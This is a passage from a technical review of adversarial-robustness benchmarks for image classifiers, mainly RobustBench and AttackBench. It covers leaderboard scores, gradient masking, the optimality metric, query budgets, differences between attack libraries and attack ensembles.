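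AutoAttack also issues a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking. The model by Xiao and colleagues prompted this rule. Its accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when Square Attack was run with 30 random starts instead of one.

For such cases, the leaderboard has a second column, "best known robust accuracy", which shows the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other evaluation.

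### The leading scores

The model at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks is a WideResNet-94-16 from a 2024 paper on how robustness scales with model size and data, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. It labels 93.68% of unaltered test images correctly and 73.71% under attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255, so the attacks cause errors on about a fifth of the test images. Accuracy under attack was 66.56% for the leader in 2021 and is 44.04% for the network by Mądry and colleagues.

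Scores on ImageNet are lower, even though the perturbation budget is half as large. Among the leading ImageNet models that Melamed and colleagues tested in 2024, the Swin-L network had the highest robust accuracy, at 59.90% under AutoAttack. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 79.18%.

*VanillaBench* (2026) criticises RobustBench for listing only robust models, with no ordinarily trained ones for comparison. A reader can see that a model gets 79% of unaltered images right, but not how much the defence lowered that accuracy. According to *VanillaBench*, the gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed with the newest robust models but is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

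### What the ranking does not measure

DeepFool could run within RobustBench's threat models, but it would rarely change a model's score, because FAB-T and APGD-T find more of the adversarial examples within the perturbation budget.

Wasserstein attacks measure change differently, so their results can't count towards an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 score. Croce and colleagues mention Wasserstein perturbations as one attempt to match human perception better, but the new leaderboards they suggest are for other threat models, such as sparse changes and several ℓp norms at once. Readers can therefore learn little from a model's rank about how it would handle small movements of brightness across an image.

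The Shadow attack falls outside RobustBench because its perturbations are usually far larger than the benchmark's budget and the leaderboard doesn't list the certificates it spoofs. Randomized smoothing, one of the attack's two targets, also breaks the benchmark's rule against random components. RobustBench does accept deterministic certified models, but it ranks them by accuracy under attack, like any other entry.

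Croce and colleagues left out certified accuracy because the proofs often severely underestimate robustness, particularly for models whose training didn't include certification. But a good certificate makes the attack result much more informative. In Croce and Hein's tests on MNIST, a CROWN-IBP network kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its certificates prove at least 93.32%, so its true robust accuracy must lie between those two figures. Most models on the leaderboard have only the upper limit from attacks.

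The average also hides differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attacks did much more damage to the "deer" class than to other classes, while ℓ2 attacks did not. They warn that a good score does not guarantee that a model is safe to use in the real world.

### Overfitting to a fixed set of attacks

Because AutoAttack is public and fixed, researchers may keep the version of a defence that scores best against it, even if part of that version's advantage comes from blocking AutoAttack's four attacks. Croce and colleagues recognised this risk and asked for adaptive attacks, designed for one particular defence, to supplement the standard test.

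MeanSparse, the second-placed CIFAR-10 model, takes the leading network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, this appears to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, which would put it first. But RobustBench also reports an adaptive test that ran APGD with a differentiable approximation of the new operation to compute gradients. Accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network under AutoAttack. The apparent 1.6-point gain may therefore have come entirely from making AutoAttack's gradients less useful, intentionally or not.

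Attacks can also overfit to the networks used to test them, and researchers often tested new attacks on the same two or three public networks. In 2021, the best attack on the CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues beat the second-best by only 0.03 points, so a new attack could take first place by exploiting a quirk of that network. Croce and colleagues released a collection of more than 80 robust models partly so that researchers could test attacks more widely.

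Adaptive attacks can't replace the standard test, because they take expert time and each one is different. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on evaluations from other researchers and received too few to stay up to date. RobustBench therefore treats standard and adaptive attacks as complementary, and Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Adaptive attacks can also fail. Tramèr and colleagues broke several defences whose designers had already tried to attack them adaptively.

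## AttackBench: comparing attacks under the same query budget

AttackBench runs many attacks on one set of models to find which attacks come closest to the smallest perturbation that works. RobustBench, by contrast, uses one set of attacks to compare models. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench because new attacks usually beat their predecessors in the papers that introduce them, but the tests in those papers are too different to compare. For example, one paper may give the success rate at a budget of 8/255 and another the median perturbation.

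### One loop for all the attacks

AttackBench covers only attacks that follow gradients. Cinà and colleagues describe them all with one loop: compute the gradient of a loss, turn it into a direction, take a step, adjust the step size, and at the end return the best perturbation found. The attacks differ in these parts:

- **Goal:** minimum-norm or fixed-budget.
- **Starting point:** the original image, a random point, or an image that already has a wrong label.
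- **Loss:** usually cross-entropy, the difference between two logits, or the DLR loss.
- **Direction:** the raw gradient, the gradient rescaled to a set length, the steepest direction for the chosen norm, or a proximal step (explained below).
- **Step size:** fixed, or shrinking as the attack proceeds.

DeepFool and FAB are both minimum-norm attacks that use logit differences. The classification separates them mainly by starting point, which is the original image for DeepFool and a random one for FAB, although FAB's first run also starts at the original. It has no category for FAB's pull towards the original image or for its backward step, so the two attacks look more alike than they are.

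### The optimality score

AttackBench records the shortest successful perturbation that each attack finds for each image. It then takes the shortest one found by any attack, image by image, and treats these as the results of an imaginary best attack. Let ε₀ be the distance at which this best attack has broken every image, and ρ the model's accuracy on unaltered images. An attack's optimality is

(ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the best attack's curve)

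where both curves show robust accuracy against perturbation size, from 0 to ε₀. A score of 1 means that the attack matched the best result on every image, and 0 means that it broke nothing within ε₀.

The formula gives an attack a credit of ε₀ − d for breaking an image at distance d, or no credit if d is larger than ε₀. The score is the attack's total credit divided by the best possible total. Suppose two attacks run on three images that the model labels correctly:

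| Image | Distance, attack A | Distance, attack B | Credit, A | Credit, B | Best credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The best attack needs 0.9 for the third image, so ε₀ = 0.9. Attack A scores 1.0/1.2 = 83% and attack B scores 0.9/1.2 = 75%, although B has the smaller mean distance (0.60 against 0.77) and median (0.5 against 0.6). A scores higher because the score doesn't count how far A's distance on the third image exceeds ε₀.

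A single very robust image can also raise both scores and change the ranking. If both attacks need a distance of 5 for a fourth image, ε₀ rises to 5, A's score rises to 94% and B's rises to 98%, which puts B first.

Cinà and colleagues call the score on one model local optimality and its average over several models global optimality. Both depend on which attacks are compared. A new attack that finds shorter perturbations lowers the scores of the others, and if every attack misses a nearby adversarial example, you can't tell from the score.

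### The cap of 2,000 passes

Each attack may make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes through the model per image. AttackBench wraps the model in code that counts them. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack doesn't crash but makes no more progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found, because some implementations return the last one they tried.

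Under AttackBench's query budget, an attack that needs one forward and one backward pass per step can take 1,000 steps. FAB can take far fewer steps because it needs a gradient for every rival class at each step. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, one version of FAB averaged 361 forward and 1,620 backward passes, which is consistent with about 180 iterations of two forward and nine backward passes each.

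Fixed-budget attacks must split their 2,000 passes among ten runs, which gives PGD about 100 steps per run. AttackBench doubles the perturbation budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one of each, then uses the remaining runs for a binary search between those two budgets.

Some attacks use very little of the query budget. DeepFool's original code averaged 4 forward and 24 backward passes on the undefended network, because it stops as soon as the network gives a wrong label. Its score measures the quality of its perturbations without accounting for how little computation it used. The cap puts the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because its usual default is 10,000 steps and Cinà and colleagues had to shorten it to fit.

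### Models and implementations

AttackBench tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from their inventors' code and six libraries: AdvLib, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), CleverHans, DeepRobust, Foolbox and TorchAttacks. Every implementation ran with its default settings, apart from changes such as the shortened Carlini-Wagner attack. Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, but the counts they give for the two datasets add up to 650.

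They used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images. The four ImageNet models were an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. The five CIFAR-10 models were chosen to be very different from one another:

- an undefended WideResNet
- a network certified with CROWN-IBP
- a network by Stutz and colleagues, whose adversarial training aims to generalise to unfamiliar attacks
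- the network by Xiao and colleagues that masks its gradients
- a network by Wang and colleagues, adversarially trained with extra data

### How DeepFool and FAB scored

AttackBench tested DeepFool in two norms, and on CIFAR-10 it was among the five worst implementations in both. FAB did much better on four networks but failed on the fifth. The table gives ℓ2 optimality in per cent and includes DDN, the highest-ranked ℓ2 attack, for comparison.

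| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool (Foolbox) | FAB (AdvLib) | DDN (Foolbox) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2 | 96.9 | 98.0 |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.6 | 86.1 | 88.7 |
| Stutz and colleagues | 27.1 | 97.4 | 97.9 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 0.9 | 1.2 | 83.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 50.0 | 95.6 | 96.6 |
| Average | 40.6 | 75.4 | 92.9 |

On the network by Xiao and colleagues, FAB eventually produced a wrong label for 98.2% of images, but its perturbations were so large that they added almost nothing to its score. A success rate measured without a limit on perturbation size would not show this failure.

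That one network greatly affects FAB's average in every norm. The next table shows average scores with and without the network, rounded to whole numbers. The leading attack is PDPGD for ℓ1, DDN for ℓ2 and targeted APGD for ℓ∞.

| Attack and networks | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, all five | – | 41 | 47 |
| FAB, all five | 67 | 75 | 78 |
| Leading attack, all five | 93 | 93 | 98 |
| FAB, without Xiao and colleagues' | 84 | 94 | 98 |
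| Leading attack, without Xiao and colleagues' | 94 | 95 | 98 |

Where gradients are reliable, FAB performs about as well as the leading attacks in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ but is about ten points behind them in ℓ1.

### The attacks at the top

The ranking also covers ℓ0, which counts how many input values change, whatever the size of each change. These were the two highest global scores for each norm, in per cent:

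| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD 93.2, APGD 90.9 | APGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3 |
| ℓ2 | DDN 92.9, APGD 92.9 | DDN 98.6, targeted APGD 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD 97.6, APGD 97.5 | Targeted APGD 99.2, PDPGD and FMN 98.2 |

APGD is a fixed-budget attack, so its high scores show that repeating such an attack at different budgets can work as well as searching for the minimum directly. The other four are minimum-norm attacks:

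- **DDN** (decoupled direction and norm) uses the gradient only to choose a direction and sets the perturbation's length separately. It shortens the perturbation when the label is wrong and lengthens it when the label is correct.
- **FMN** (fast minimum-norm) applies a similar idea to all four norms. After a success it shrinks the allowed radius towards the length of the best perturbation so far, and otherwise it expands the radius.
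- **PDPGD** (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) adds a penalty for failing to change the label, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does, but adjusts the penalty's weight during the run instead of searching for it in separate runs. A proximal step then reduces the norm directly. In ℓ1, this sets small changes to exactly zero.
- **σ-zero** replaces the count of changed values, which has no useful gradient, with a smooth approximation. It also resets very small changes to zero, using a threshold that it adapts as it runs.

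Nearly all the top attacks make the step length independent of the gradient's length, and none of the first-place attacks uses a fixed step size. Cinà and colleagues treat these features as part of what makes an attack good, but the attacks differ in many ways at once, so the ranking can't isolate the effect of each feature. DeepFool also rescales the gradient, yet it came near the bottom. The basic iterative method, an early relative of PGD, came third in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 with a fixed step size.

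A faster attack may be worth a slightly lower score. On ImageNet in ℓ1, PDPGD scored 0.7 points lower than APGD but took 339 seconds instead of 1,086.

### When the same attack gives different results

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, which leaves little room for variation, and its ℓ∞ scores were the same in all five libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested. Scores for more complicated attacks varied widely. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% with its original code and about 26% in ART. The main difference was that ART starts APGD from five random points by default and the original code from one, so ART's version used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets.

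However, the original code doesn't always score best. On ImageNet in ℓ∞, AdvLib's APGD scored 97.0% and the original scored 39.1%. AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy.

Nor is one library always better than another. These are the ℓ2 scores of the Carlini-Wagner attack on two of the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Library | Stutz and colleagues | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
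| CleverHans | 95.2% | 44.0% |
| ART | 88.6% | 46.6% |
| Foolbox | 77.0% | 58.3% |

All three versions broke at least 99% of images on the first network. On the second, Foolbox broke 99.6%, but CleverHans broke only 76.3% and ART 71.5%. An evaluator who used only CleverHans would have found perturbations close to the shortest known for the first network but overestimated the robustness of the second.

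DeepFool's results also depend on which library implements it. On the undefended network, Foolbox's version scored 67.2% with about 160 passes per image. ART's version used all 2,000 allowed passes, took 14 times as long and scored 47.9%.

Some of these low scores reflect default settings that suit a larger allowance. ART's five restarts might help APGD if it had more passes. Other problems were plain programming errors. Cinà and colleagues say that they found five and describe three:

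- The TorchAttacks version of DeepFool crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
- Foolbox's FMN can crash during its projection step in ℓ0.
- The original code for an attack by Brendel and Bethge crashes unless every image in the batch has a wrong label at the start.

Unlike a crash, a poor default produces no error, so reporting only "we used APGD" leaves out details that can change a paper's result. In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues warn against relying on library attacks without checking them first, especially where safety or regulation is at stake.

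### From the best attack to the best combination

Scionis and colleagues, who include several of AttackBench's creators, point out that the benchmark scores each attack separately and gives every attack the same query budget. Two strong attacks may fool the model on the same images in the same way, so running both wastes computation. A weaker attack may find small perturbations that the strong ones miss.

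They therefore divide one query budget among seven minimum-norm attacks. At each step, their algorithm gives more passes to whichever attack raises the average optimality most per extra pass. They chose the allocations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The average scores of the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the allocations did not overfit.

The best single attack may not be part of the best ensemble. DDN led AttackBench's ℓ2 ranking but received no passes in any of the ℓ2 ensembles, even with 12,000 available. ALMA, which wasn't in the top five for ℓ2 on either dataset, received 1,000 of the first 4,000 passes.

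With 12,000 passes, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on all 13 test models in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. This comparison favours the ensembles, because the reference curve comes from the same seven attacks and ignores any shorter perturbation that only AutoAttack finds. Compared on robust accuracy alone, at AutoAttack's usual budgets, the ensembles did at least as well on all 13 models in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1, but on only 5 in ℓ∞. AutoAttack also needed less computation, averaging at most about 7,000 passes per image, because it stops once it has broken an image.

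### Wasserstein and Shadow attacks need other scores

Optimality compares distances, so it can't rank Wasserstein attacks together with ℓp attacks, because no single factor converts a Wasserstein distance into an ℓp distance for every image. Wasserstein attacks could have their own ranking, with the best result of any Wasserstein attack as the reference. Researchers would first have to agree on which perturbations are allowed, since the 2020 papers scale the radius differently and not all the attacks keep pixel values within the valid range. They would also have to measure running time, because counting passes through the network leaves out the computation needed to project onto a Wasserstein ball.

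An optimality score would penalise the Shadow attack for the large perturbations it needs to spoof a certificate. A fairer test would measure the spoofed radius and how noticeable the change is to a person. It would also need a cap far higher than 2,000 passes, because the Shadow attack runs a forward and a backward pass on each of 400 noisy copies per step and would reach that cap during the third of its 300 steps.

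*AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, is a newer software version of the benchmark. It includes DeepFool and FAB, and adds SuperDeepFool, which was missing from the published ranking. Its list of attacks doesn't include the Shadow attack or any Wasserstein attack.

Scionis and colleagues say their framework could cover black-box attacks, attacks that add a visible patch and attacks that change an image's semantic features, because it requires only one distance per image. They note that the unit of computation would have to change. A common distance would be harder to find, since there is no natural way to convert between the size of a patch and the angle of a rotation.
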